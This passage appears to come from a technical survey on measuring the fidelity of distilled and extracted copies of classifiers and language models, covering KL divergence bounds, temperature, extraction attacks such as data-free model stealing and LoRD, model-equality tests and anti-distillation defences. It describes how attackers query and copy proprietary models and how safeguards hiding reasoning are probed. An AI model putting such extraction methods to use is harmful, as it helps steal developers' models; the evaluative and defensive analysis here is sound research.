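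Forward KL has no upper limit. It is infinite if the copy gives zero probability to a label with a nonzero teacher probability. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but rounding can. Evaluators avoid the problem by replacing zeros with a small positive value, and the mean can then depend on the value they chose. Each label's term is weighted by its teacher probability, so a label with zero teacher probability adds nothing. Labels with very small teacher probabilities also count for very little, so a copy can get their probabilities badly wrong with little effect on the divergence.

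### When a small divergence guarantees the same label

Two models that predict different labels can have a lower KL divergence than two that predict the same label, as Goel and colleagues' two-class examples show. The pair with different labels (probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 against 0.49 and 0.51) has a divergence of 0.02 × log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.0008 nats. The pair with the same label (0.99 and 0.01 against 0.51 and 0.49) has a divergence of about 0.62 nats, nearly 800 times as much.

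*Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) uses this gap to generate artificial training images for a student. Its method looks for images on which the KL between teacher and student is high but both models still give the same label. Without the same-label condition, the search might just find outliers, whereas the condition favours images close to the boundary between two classes.

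A small enough KL does guarantee the same label, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a limit that works for any number of classes. It concerns the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

½ Σ |p_i − q_i| ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

Let m be the teacher's top margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities. For the copy to prefer another label, its probability for the teacher's top label must fall, or its probability for the rival must rise, until the two are at least level. These two changes have to add up to m or more, so the total variation distance is at least m/2. By Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is then at least m²/2. Turned round, this says that teacher and copy must give the same label whenever

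KL(p‖q) < m² / 2

For two classes we can also work out the exact value, which is the divergence of a copy that gives both classes 0.5:

| Teacher's probabilities | Margin | Pinsker's limit m²/2 | Lowest KL at which the label can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.368 |
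| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.480 | 0.637 |

Pinsker's limit is nearly exact for narrow margins and somewhat conservative for wide ones. For example, the copy with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 has a KL divergence of 0.62 nats, above the limit of 0.480, but gives the same label as its teacher.

The tolerable divergence therefore depends on how confident the teacher is. At the average margins Dutta and colleagues measured for Llama2-70b chat, the limit is 0.29 nats for right answers and 0.09 for wrong ones. This fits their finding that compression changes wrong answers more often.

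A mean KL gives a weaker guarantee. When a label changes on an input with a margin of at least m, the KL on that input is at least m²/2, so this can happen on at most a share of 2 × (mean KL) / m² of the inputs. With a mean of 0.01 nats, at most 8% of all inputs can have both a margin of 0.5 or more and a changed label. Stanton and colleagues' mean of 0.836 nats gives no guarantee, because 0.69 nats are enough to change the label even when the teacher is completely certain, so they had to measure the 77.2% agreement separately.

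Small KL values also make a copy look closer to its teacher than it is, because near zero the difference in probabilities shrinks roughly with the square root of the KL. A divergence of 0.01 nats still allows a total variation distance of about 7%, and one of 0.0001 nats allows about 0.7%.

### Temperature

When developers distil at a raised temperature T, the KL divergence compares the softened outputs of the teacher and the copy. It measures something different at each temperature, and at high temperatures it becomes a comparison of their logits.

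The reason is that exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T when T is large. With N classes, each of the copy's probabilities is then approximately 1/N + (z_i − z̄) / (NT), where z_i is its logit and z̄ the mean of its logits, and the same holds for the teacher's logits v_i. For two sets of probabilities that are almost equal, KL is approximately ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)² / p_i. Putting these together gives

T² × KL ≈ (1 / 2N) Σ [ (z_i − z̄) − (v_i − v̄) ]²

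The right-hand side is half the square of the logit distance, which is the root mean squared difference between the centred logits.

Hinton and colleagues assumed that the teacher's logits and the copy's logits each average zero. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, dropped this assumption and found that it fails in practice. On CIFAR-100, the sum of the teacher's logits stayed close to zero, while the sum of the copy's drifted further away as the temperature rose. They think this drift makes it harder for the copy to fully match the teacher's logits, and recommend training on the squared difference between raw logits instead of on KL divergence. The drift doesn't change the copy's output probabilities, because softmax cancels it.

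Kim and colleagues show that as the temperature T approaches zero, the gradient of the loss depends only on whether the teacher's and copy's top labels match. Raising T therefore shifts the loss from label agreement toward logit matching.

Higher temperatures often produce better students, though how much better depends on the student's size. The smallest student that Kim and colleagues tested reached 72.9% accuracy with T = 1, 75.2% with T = 20 and 75.5% with the squared difference of logits. The largest reached 79.7%, 79.8% and 80.3%. Hinton and colleagues found that very small students do better at intermediate temperatures. On handwritten digits, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units per hidden layer, but the best range for students with only 30 units was 2.5 to 4. They suggest that a student that small gains by ignoring the most negative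 logits. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show which temperature gives the most faithful copy.

KL divergence scores computed at different temperatures can't be compared with each other. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which a temperature of 3 turns the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Suppose a teacher gives the original probabilities and has two copies. Copy A gives 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, which swaps the probabilities of the two unlikely labels. Copy B gives 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, which keeps the ratio between those two labels but is less sure of the top label.

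| Temperature | KL for copy A | KL for copy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |

Copy A is closer to the teacher at T = 1, and copy B is closer at T = 3 and T = 20. Both have a much lower divergence at T = 20 than at T = 1, although neither copy has changed. Some papers multiply the divergence by T², as Hinton's training loss does, which would give 0.34 for copy A and 0.17 for copy B at T = 3.

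*Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) argues that the teacher and student need not share a temperature, and that the temperature can also vary from input to input. When their temperatures differ, a divergence of zero does not mean that the models' outputs are equal at the same temperature. If the teacher's temperature is 2 and the student's is 4, a perfect match requires the student's logits to be twice the teacher's, up to an added constant, which makes the student more confident than the teacher when both run at T = 1. It is therefore sensible to measure fidelity with both models at the temperature people will use, normally 1, whatever temperature the developer used in training.

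### Vanishing gradients and the L1 loss

KL is the usual loss for training a copy, but one line of work on extraction attacks has abandoned it. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who has no suitable images to send as queries. The attacker instead uses a separate network, the generator, to turn random noise into images. They alternate between training the generator to produce images on which teacher and copy disagree and training the copy to match the teacher on those images.

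Truong and colleagues claim that KL works badly here because its gradients vanish as the copy approaches the teacher. The generator uses the gradients with respect to the image's pixels to change its images so that the disagreement increases. If these gradients shrink towards zero, the generator stops learning and the copy no longer gets informative queries. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) had already criticised both KL and squared error for the same reason. It calls these losses very effective in ordinary distillation, where the inputs are fixed and no generator depends on the gradient.

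The argument starts by writing the teacher's probability as p_i = q_i (1 + δ_i), where δ_i goes to zero as the copy improves. The gradient of the KL loss with respect to the image is then a sum in which every term contains a factor δ_i. Truong and colleagues replace KL with the L1 loss, the sum of absolute differences between the logits:

L1 = Σ |v_i − z_i|

The L1 gradient has +1 or −1 where the KL gradient has δ_i, so it doesn't shrink merely because the logits are close. Both gradients also contain the difference between how the teacher's logits and the copy's logits respond to a change in the image. If the copy learns to respond as the teacher does, this difference shrinks, and so does the L1 gradient. In the paper's measurements, both gradients shrank during training, the L1 gradient more slowly. The paper presents its claim about the gradients as a hypothesis and acknowledges that a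 rigorous proof would need further assumptions.

In attacks by Truong and colleagues, copies trained with the L1 loss were much more accurate than copies trained with KL divergence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the teacher was 95.5% accurate. After 20 million queries, the copy reached 88.1% with L1 and 76.7% with KL. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the teacher was 96.2% accurate. After 2 million queries, the copy reached 95.2% with L1 and 84.7% with KL.

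Part of the advantage comes from how they recovered the logits. The teacher returned probabilities, so they took logarithms and subtracted the mean over the classes, which works because the teacher's logits average almost exactly zero. When they skipped the subtraction, the L1 copy reached only 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than the copy trained with KL. Adding a constant to every logit leaves KL unchanged but shifts every term of the L1 loss. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) later reported a gain of only 3% from L1, for a different attack.

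The gradient of KL divergence fades as the copy approaches a perfect match with its teacher. This is a problem for further training, but it doesn't make KL divergence a worse measure of a finished copy, because evaluation doesn't use the gradient.

### Distributional equivalence

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, make divergence the very definition of a successful extraction. They pair each query Q with the label that a model predicts for it. Two models are distributionally equivalent if these pairs have the same joint distribution for both, wherever the queries come from:

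D( Pr(f(Q), Q) ‖ Pr(g(Q), Q) ) = 0 for every distribution of Q

D can be any divergence, and they mostly use KL. Both models receive the same queries, so each query's probability cancels out of the ratio, and the joint KL is the mean KL over the queries. For a single distribution of queries, the definition therefore requires a mean KL of zero.

Requiring the definition to hold "for every distribution" is far stricter. For any input, there is a distribution that always produces it, so the teacher and copy must give equal probabilities on every possible input. This is functional equivalence applied to probabilities. The copy's weights can still differ from the teacher's, and its logits can differ by a constant.

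Karmakar and Basu's attack has a weaker objective, which is to minimise the divergence over the copy and the query distribution together. An attacker could technically meet this objective by choosing only queries on which the models already match. Their algorithm instead picks, in each round, the inputs about which the copy is most uncertain, narrows them to a varied subset, and keeps those most similar to earlier queries that the copy got wrong.

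Karmakar and Basu state that the KL divergence is at most the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the copy's output. The divergence actually equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the teacher's output, so their bound holds only if the copy's output has no more entropy than the teacher's. If the teacher outputs probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the copy outputs 0.51 and 0.49, their bound is −0.019 nats, but the true divergence is 0.62 nats.

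Karmakar and Basu copied a teacher that returned only labels, and their copies' mean KL divergence from it was roughly a quarter to half that of copies made with five other ways of choosing queries. In one test, they used 8,429 ImageNet photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.8% accuracy, and the copy reached 56.1%. With accuracies that far apart, the two can agree on at most about 64% of test images, so the copy was still far from equivalent to its teacher.

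### What an average hides

Two copies tested on 1,000 inputs can have the same mean KL divergence but differ in which of the teacher's labels they could change. Suppose the first has a divergence of 0.01 nats on every input, while the second has 0.001 on 980 inputs and 0.451 on the other 20, so both have a mean of 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the first copy can change the label only where the teacher's margin is about 0.14 or less. The second could change labels with margins well above 0.8 on its 20 high-divergence inputs.

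The median is even more misleading, because it is 0.01 for the first copy and 0.001 for the second, which makes the second look ten times better. High percentiles show the difference. The 99th percentile, which only 1% of inputs exceed, is 0.01 for the first copy and 0.451 for the second. A percentile can still miss failures that are rarer than its cut-off, and with 1,000 inputs the 99th percentile depends on about ten of them. Finding rare failures therefore requires a larger test set and a check of the largest individual values.

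A few inputs can also dominate the mean, because KL has no upper limit. If the teacher is certain of a label and the copy gives it a probability of one in a million, that input has a divergence of 13.8 nats. One such input among 1,000 adds 0.014 nats to the mean, more than the entire divergence of either copy above. Karmakar and Basu plot the median next to the mean, which helps because a mean far above the median suggests a long tail of inputs with high divergence.

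Percentiles show how high the KL is on the worst inputs, but not what those inputs have in common. An evaluator can check whether they share a class by computing the mean KL for each class, grouping inputs by the teacher's top label so that correct labels aren't needed. Hinton and colleagues trained a student that never saw a 3, and its errors were concentrated in that class. Before they corrected its bias for 3s, it made 206 errors on the 10,000 test digits (about 2%), and 133 of those were on the 1,010 images of 3s. Its error rate was 13% on 3s and 0.8% on all other digits.

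Raising the bias for 3s by 3.5 was the correction that worked best. Suppose a copy is perfect except that its logit for 3s is too low by this amount. If the teacher gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a 3, the divergence on that image is 1.09 nats. If the teacher gives it a probability of 0.001, the divergence is only 0.0025 nats. The fault would therefore barely raise the average divergence over a test set with few 3s, but it would be obvious in a table of divergence by class.

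## Measuring the match between two language models

A classifier gives one set of probabilities for each input, while a language model gives a new set for every token it writes, and each set depends on the text so far. An evaluator can therefore compare two language models one token at a time or over a whole text. A copy that looks almost perfect token by token can still be easy to tell from its teacher over a whole text.

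### From one token to a whole text

At each step, the system draws one token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the context, which consists of the prompt and any tokens already written. The teacher's probability for a whole text y of L tokens is therefore a product:

P(y) = p(y_1 | c_1) × p(y_2 | c_2) × … × p(y_L | c_L)

Here c_t is the context just before token t. The copy's probability Q(y) is the same product with q in place of p.

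The per-token KL divergence uses the same formula as for classifiers, with the next token in place of the class. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the log-ratio of P(y) to Q(y) is the sum of the log-ratios for the individual tokens. Averaging over the texts that the teacher writes gives the KL divergence of the whole text:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[ KL( p(· | c_t) ‖ q(· | c_t) ) ]

where E is the average over contexts in the teacher's own texts. It matters that the contexts come from there. Suppose both models begin a two-token text with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. After A their probabilities are equal, but after B the per-token KL is 1 nat. The whole-text KL is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 nats, while an evaluator who gave the two contexts equal weight would get 0.5. Human-written test passages can distort the result in the same way if the teacher would rarely write anything like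 them.

If a copy has an average KL of 0.02 nats per token, the total for a 500-token answer is 500 × 0.02 = 10 nats. The teacher's probability for a single token is on average e^0.02 ≈ 1.02 times the copy's, but for the whole answer the factor is e^10, or about 22,000.

Someone who knows both models' probabilities can guess which one wrote a text by checking which gives it the higher probability. The guess is right about 54% of the time with one token and about 99% of the time with 500. These figures assume that the total log-ratio of the two models' probabilities comes from many small, independent differences. The log-ratio per token then has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of about twice that, so over 500 tokens the total has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.5.

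A total of 10 nats can also come from a few extreme texts. If a copy matches its teacher on 99% of texts but has a log-ratio of 1,000 nats on the other 1%, the mean is still about 10 nats.

### What the interface leaves out

An evaluator with full access to both models can generate text with the teacher, run the copy over the same tokens and compute the KL at every position. Commercial interfaces rarely allow this. Some return only the log-probability of the token that the system chose. The average of log p − log q over those tokens still converges to the KL, but it is noisy. In the example above, its standard deviation per token is about 0.2, ten times the KL, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL takes about 10,000 tokens.

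Other interfaces return log-probabilities for the k likeliest tokens. (Such answers can also help an attacker recover a language model's last layer.) Suppose the teacher's probabilities for four tokens are 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the copy's are 0.63, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.15, and the interface shows the teacher's values for the first two only. The estimate then depends on what the evaluator does about the rest:

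| Calculation | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| All four tokens (the true value) | 0.066 |
| Add up the terms for the two visible tokens | 0.095 |
| Rescale the visible probabilities so that they add up to 1 | 0 |
| Merge the hidden tokens into a single "other" token | 0.031 |

Merging is the safest shortcut because it can never raise the KL, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. The other two shortcuts can give a result that is too high or too low.

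If the interface returns only text, an evaluator can give the teacher the same context many times and count how often it returns each token. Random variation in the counts makes even a perfect copy appear to differ from the teacher. With ten plausible tokens and 100 draws, the estimated KL divergence averages about 0.045 nats when the true value is zero, more than twice the 0.02 in the example. Counting whole texts doesn't work, because the same long text almost never appears twice.

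Ranking copies is easier, because the teacher's entropy is the same for every copy and cancels out. If the teacher's texts have an average log-probability of −600 nats under copy A and −608 under copy B, A's whole-text KL is 8 nats lower, even though neither copy's KL is known.

Two models' predictions can't be compared directly token by token if the models use different tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens). One model may treat "extraction" as a single token while another splits it into "extract" and "ion", so the positions don't line up. The probabilities of the whole text are still comparable, but the per-token averages aren't. For example, a total of 10 nats is 0.020 per token if the text has 500 tokens and 0.025 if it has 400. Dividing by the number of characters avoids this problem. A small error remains because a model can often produce the same characters through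 several token sequences, and evaluators usually count only the standard one.

Hidden reasoning can also distort an estimate. Suppose a teacher reasons its way to "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and after reasoning gives the word it is about to write a probability close to 1. A copy that answers without reasoning and gives each word a probability of 0.5 matches the teacher's visible answers perfectly, so the KL divergence between their visible answers is 0. But comparing the probabilities the two models report gives an estimate of about log(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats. Two models can also have identical visible answers and quite different reasoning, because the KL of the answers alone is never larger than the KL of the reasoning and answers together.

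Sampling settings change the probabilities too. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.8, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. A copy that reproduced this output exactly would have a KL of zero from the teacher with top-p, but an infinite KL from the teacher without it. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so its output shows only which token the teacher gives the highest probability in each context. An estimate of KL therefore needs to use the same settings for both models, and those settings need to be reported with it.

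### Tests that need only samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares models using only the texts they generate, without their probabilities. The method is meant for customers who suspect that a service is running an altered version of the model it advertises. The customer collects texts from the service and from a trusted reference model, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both samples could come from the same distribution.

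The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. "The red car" and "the blue car" match at two positions out of three. From these counts it computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, texts from different samples resemble each other as much as texts within one sample do, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the customer repeats the calculation with two samples from the reference model or shuffles the texts between the two original samples. Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags an identical model 5% of the time.

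In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, each for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The altered models were quantised versions or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected 16-bit versions of the models much less often. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, and after a single pass through the data the test detected the change more than half of the time.

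Gao and colleagues compared 13 language models whose tokenisers differed, so they had to convert the answers from tokens to characters. The conversion made compression and watermarks harder to detect, but the test could still tell almost every pair of models apart 100% of the time. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, two of which it told apart 75% and 76% of the time. When they tested commercial services for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 differed detectably from the weights that Meta had released.

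For a distilled copy, estimating the distance from its teacher is more useful than testing whether the two differ. Hardly any copy has exactly its teacher's distribution, so a sensitive test with enough samples will nearly always find a difference, and a test that finds none may only have had too few samples. The MMD estimates how far apart two models are, and Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family were closer together than models of the same size. An evaluator could compare the copy's distance from its teacher with an independent control model's distance from the same teacher.

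Counting matches position by position also misses some differences, because the measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model writes "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another writes "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, their MMD is zero even though they never write the same text. Gao and colleagues accepted this kind of weakness because measures that can detect every difference need many more samples.

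The same test did worse in later trials on smaller models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected quantised versions less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which was no better than its false alarm rate. The distance between two instances of the same model could also be quite large, even with a reputable provider, because the instances ran on different software.

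If an evaluator can run one of the two models locally, its probabilities can help compare them. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that samples one answer per prompt from the remote model and typically 100 from the local one. The test scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens. If the two models have the same distribution, the remote answer's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the local scores. This test would suit someone who has the copy's weights but can see only the teacher's text.

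### What extraction studies measure

Studies of extraction attacks on language models mostly report task scores. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to copy OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5-turbo, using fewer than 100 queries per task. The usual attack trains the copy directly on the teacher's answers. In their method, LoRD, the copy also writes two answers of its own to each query. After a training step, the program checks which of the two has gained more probability, treats it as the better one and trains the copy to prefer it. A second term in the loss pulls the copy towards the teacher's answer.

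They describe the resulting copy as "statistically similar" to its teacher on tasks that need no extra knowledge, such as turning data into sentences, and only 0 to 3 percentage points worse on translation and question answering. Those claims rest on scores such as BLEU and BERTScore. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore uses a neural network to compare their meanings. Because the reference answers come from the test datasets, not the teacher, the teacher and copy can be equally close to the reference without being close to each other, as with task accuracy.

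| Task | Score | Llama before the attack | Copy (LoRD) | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text (E2E NLG) | BLEU-4 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| Data to text (E2E NLG) | BERTScore | 89.1 | 91.7 | 94.2 |
| Czech to English | BLEU-4 | 10.5 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| Physical reasoning (PIQA) | Accuracy | 62.2 | 78.5 | 82.8 |

On the data-to-text task, the copy matches its teacher in BLEU but closes only half of the gap in BERTScore. The gaps of 6.4 points in translation and 4.3 in physical reasoning are also larger than the 3 points claimed. The translation attack used only 16 queries, which can hardly have taught the copy Czech. More likely, it learned from the examples how to apply abilities it already had. This would fit the finding that the copies improved only slightly after the first few examples.

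Liang, Ye and colleagues define "fidelity" as the copy's task score divided by the teacher's. One copy of GPT-4o has a fidelity of 1.17 by this definition, whereas a measure of agreement couldn't exceed 1. For safety training, they report that the copy's answers became less toxic, but they don't include the teacher's score in the comparison, so the reader can't tell how closely the two match.

They also compared token probabilities, and these are the most direct evidence of a match in the study. The interface returned at most five tokens per position, so the KL values are subject to the truncation problem described above. They report Spearman's rank correlation as well, which is 1 if two models put the tokens in the same order of probability. On test data:

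| Model | KL from teacher | Rank correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before the attack | 0.471 | 0.680 |
| Copy trained with LoRD | 0.033 | 0.640 |
| Copy trained directly on the answers | 0.032 | 0.274 |

The two copies match the teacher equally well by KL but differ widely in rank correlation. KL depends mostly on the most likely tokens, while rank correlation counts every place in the order equally. By rank correlation, the original Llama model was closer to the teacher than either copy is. Even a KL of 0.033 at every step would add up to about 16 nats over 500 tokens. Liang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they measured extraction by performance and left lower-level similarity, such as a match between neurons, for future work.

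Human judges can also overestimate a match. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the copies as competitive with ChatGPT, but benchmarks showed that they closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style more than its factual knowledge.

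That result comes from an earlier generation of models, and it did not rule out copying a narrow skill with suitable data. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, collected a large Qwen model's answers to mathematical problems and trained two small models on them. On the GSM8K word problems, one student's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 73.4% and the other's from 23.7% to 73.2%. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer, because the students began as base models and had to answer without examples. The comparison also includes no students trained on the datasets' own worked solutions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on this teacher.

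### What developers have reported

The companies' public accusations mostly concern queries. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based this on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the attribution is right, this is strong evidence that the companies were collecting training data.

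Other developers made similar complaints in the same month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* that Google complained of attempts to clone its Gemini model with up to 100,000 queries.

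The benefit to the accused companies is harder to establish. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question. Training comparison models without Claude's answers would measure it, but only the laboratories could easily do this.

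Strong performance alone also doesn't show that a model was distilled from another. In October 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese company Zhipu had extracted cyber capabilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that a US centre had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable model with downloadable weights. That rating doesn't show where the model's capabilities came from.

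A controlled experiment can directly measure how much capability a student gains from its teacher's reasoning. OpenAI describes an internal study in which every training run starts from the same pretrained student. The baseline uses only what customers normally see, and the comparison adds the teacher's exact reasoning. Everything else stays the same, so any extra cyber capability in the second case can be attributed to the reasoning. However, a student could gain this capability without matching the teacher's answers or probabilities in general.

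To measure equivalence, an evaluator would have to give the teacher and the suspected copy the same prompts and report their agreement or distance, then do the same with an independent control in place of the copy. Anthropic's February statement contains no such comparison between Claude and any of the three companies' models. A comparison would also need care, because a service that forwards queries to the teacher would agree with it almost perfectly even if nobody had trained a copy. According to The Tribune, Anthropic later alleged that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models were forwarded to Claude.

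### How defence studies measure success

Developers often judge their defences by how much data an attacker can still collect. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now extract tokens of Claude's reasoning at a rate "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the 90 to 99% reduction Anthropic announced in October. OpenAI measured how often automated attacks could recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. The average success rate was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Both results concern the supply of training data, and a copy's quality need not fall in proportion to that supply, particularly if the copy learns most of what it needs from the first few examples.

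Diao and colleagues measured the student's accuracy instead. Their defence targets attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. A language model's answer depends on the query and on random numbers, and the defence controls only the random numbers. When several accounts send similar queries, the system uses one set of random numbers for the first such query from every account, another set for the second, and so on. Each account still receives answers with the usual probabilities, but an attacker who combines the accounts' answers finds many near-duplicates. In the simplest version, which ignores the content of the queries, 50 accounts with 20,000 queries each would supply only 20,000 different answers instead of a million.

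They count the defence as successful if the student does worse on benchmarks:

| Student and test | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

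The students kept between 56% and 81% of their gains, so the defence made distillation less effective without preventing it. (The paper's text gives smaller remaining gains on GSM8K, which don't match the accuracies in its own table.)

Accuracy is a suitable measure for evaluating a defence against competitors who want to copy a skill. But it doesn't measure how closely the students' answers match the teacher's, and it wouldn't reveal hidden traits that distillation can pass from teacher to student.

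For image generators, Diao and colleagues measured the distance to the teacher with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. They trained the same small student on images from a large teacher and, separately, from a smaller one. Without the defence, the large teacher's student had an FID of 8.50 from real photographs and 4.53 from its teacher's images. The smaller teacher's student had FIDs of 9.39 and 2.80. The large teacher's student therefore produced more realistic images, even though it matched its teacher less closely.

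## Distillation as the baseline for extraction attacks

Anyone who can query a model can distil it without knowing how it works inside. Some extraction attacks, however, are said to exploit the network's structure, for example the points at which its ReLU neurons switch on, to recover something about its layers or weights. High label agreement or a low KL divergence isn't enough to support such a claim, because ordinary distillation might have produced the same score. The attack's copy should therefore match the model more closely than a distilled copy made with the same queries, data, architecture and computing time.

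Let F_A be the fidelity of the attack's copy, F_D that of a distilled copy and F_C that of an independent control, which is a model trained for the same task without this teacher's outputs. If all three are measured on the same inputs and in the same way, then

F_A − F_C = (F_A − F_D) + (F_D − F_C)

The first bracket is what the attack adds, and the second is what ordinary imitation gains from the teacher's answers. For example, if the attack's copy agrees with the teacher on 93% of inputs, the distilled copy on 92% and the control on 88%, imitation accounts for four of the attack's five points over the control.

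An attack that fails to beat distillation on ordinary test data may still have recovered some structure, but its advantage would have to appear elsewhere, such as on unusual inputs or in the weights. Beating the distilled copy doesn't prove that an attack recovered structure, since a better training recipe could have the same effect.

### Four models to compare with the teacher

An independent control is the simplest comparison, but it leaves some explanations open. Three others help to close them:

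| Model compared with the teacher | What it learns from | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control | The same inputs with their correct labels | Any model that learns this task agrees this often |
| Student of a second teacher | The same inputs with another teacher's outputs | Distillation raises agreement whichever teacher supplies the outputs |
| Retrained teacher | The teacher's own data and recipe, with a new random seed | The data and recipe determine most of the answers |
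| Distilled copy | This teacher's outputs, with a standard loss | Ordinary imitation is enough |

Soft targets often make a student more accurate, and a more accurate student tends to agree more with any accurate model. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues train a second student the same way with an independently trained teacher, and measure how well it matches the first teacher. If both students match the first teacher equally well, the first student's agreement comes from learning the task well rather than from imitating its teacher.

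The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Retraining the teacher with a new seed shows how much two runs of the same training procedure differ by chance. A copy that agrees with the original more often than the retrained teacher does must have learned something specific to the original run. Usually only the owner can make this comparison, because it requires the teacher's training data.

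### An ImageNet classifier and its control

Jagielski and colleagues included an independent control in their largest experiment. The teacher was a 193-million-parameter image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it had an accuracy of 84.2% and a top-5 accuracy of 97.2%, which is the share of images whose correct label was among its five most likely labels.

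The attackers used ImageNet's public training photographs, about 1.3 million in all, as queries. They trained one set of copies on the teacher's probabilities, at a distillation temperature of 1.5, and a set of controls on ImageNet's own labels. The results include a "top-5 fidelity", presumably the share of images for which the teacher's top label is among the copy's five likeliest:

| Copy's architecture | Share of photographs used | Control (public labels) | Copy (teacher's outputs) | Gain in points |
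|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 82.95% | 84.18% | 1.23 |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 84.96% | 86.36% | 1.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 93.93% | 94.64% | 0.71 |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 95.11% | 96.24% | 1.13 |

With all the photographs, the ResNet-50 copy has a top-5 fidelity of 94.64%, but the same network reached 93.93% without any of the teacher's outputs. Using those outputs removed only about 12% of the mismatches.

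The other conditions had larger effects than the teacher did. Using all the photographs instead of a tenth of them raised the ResNet-50 control's score by 11 points. Going from 50 layers to 200 raised it by another 1.2 points, so the larger control matched the teacher better than the smaller copy did. If an attack used the larger network and its baseline used the smaller one, the attack could appear to succeed only because its network was larger.

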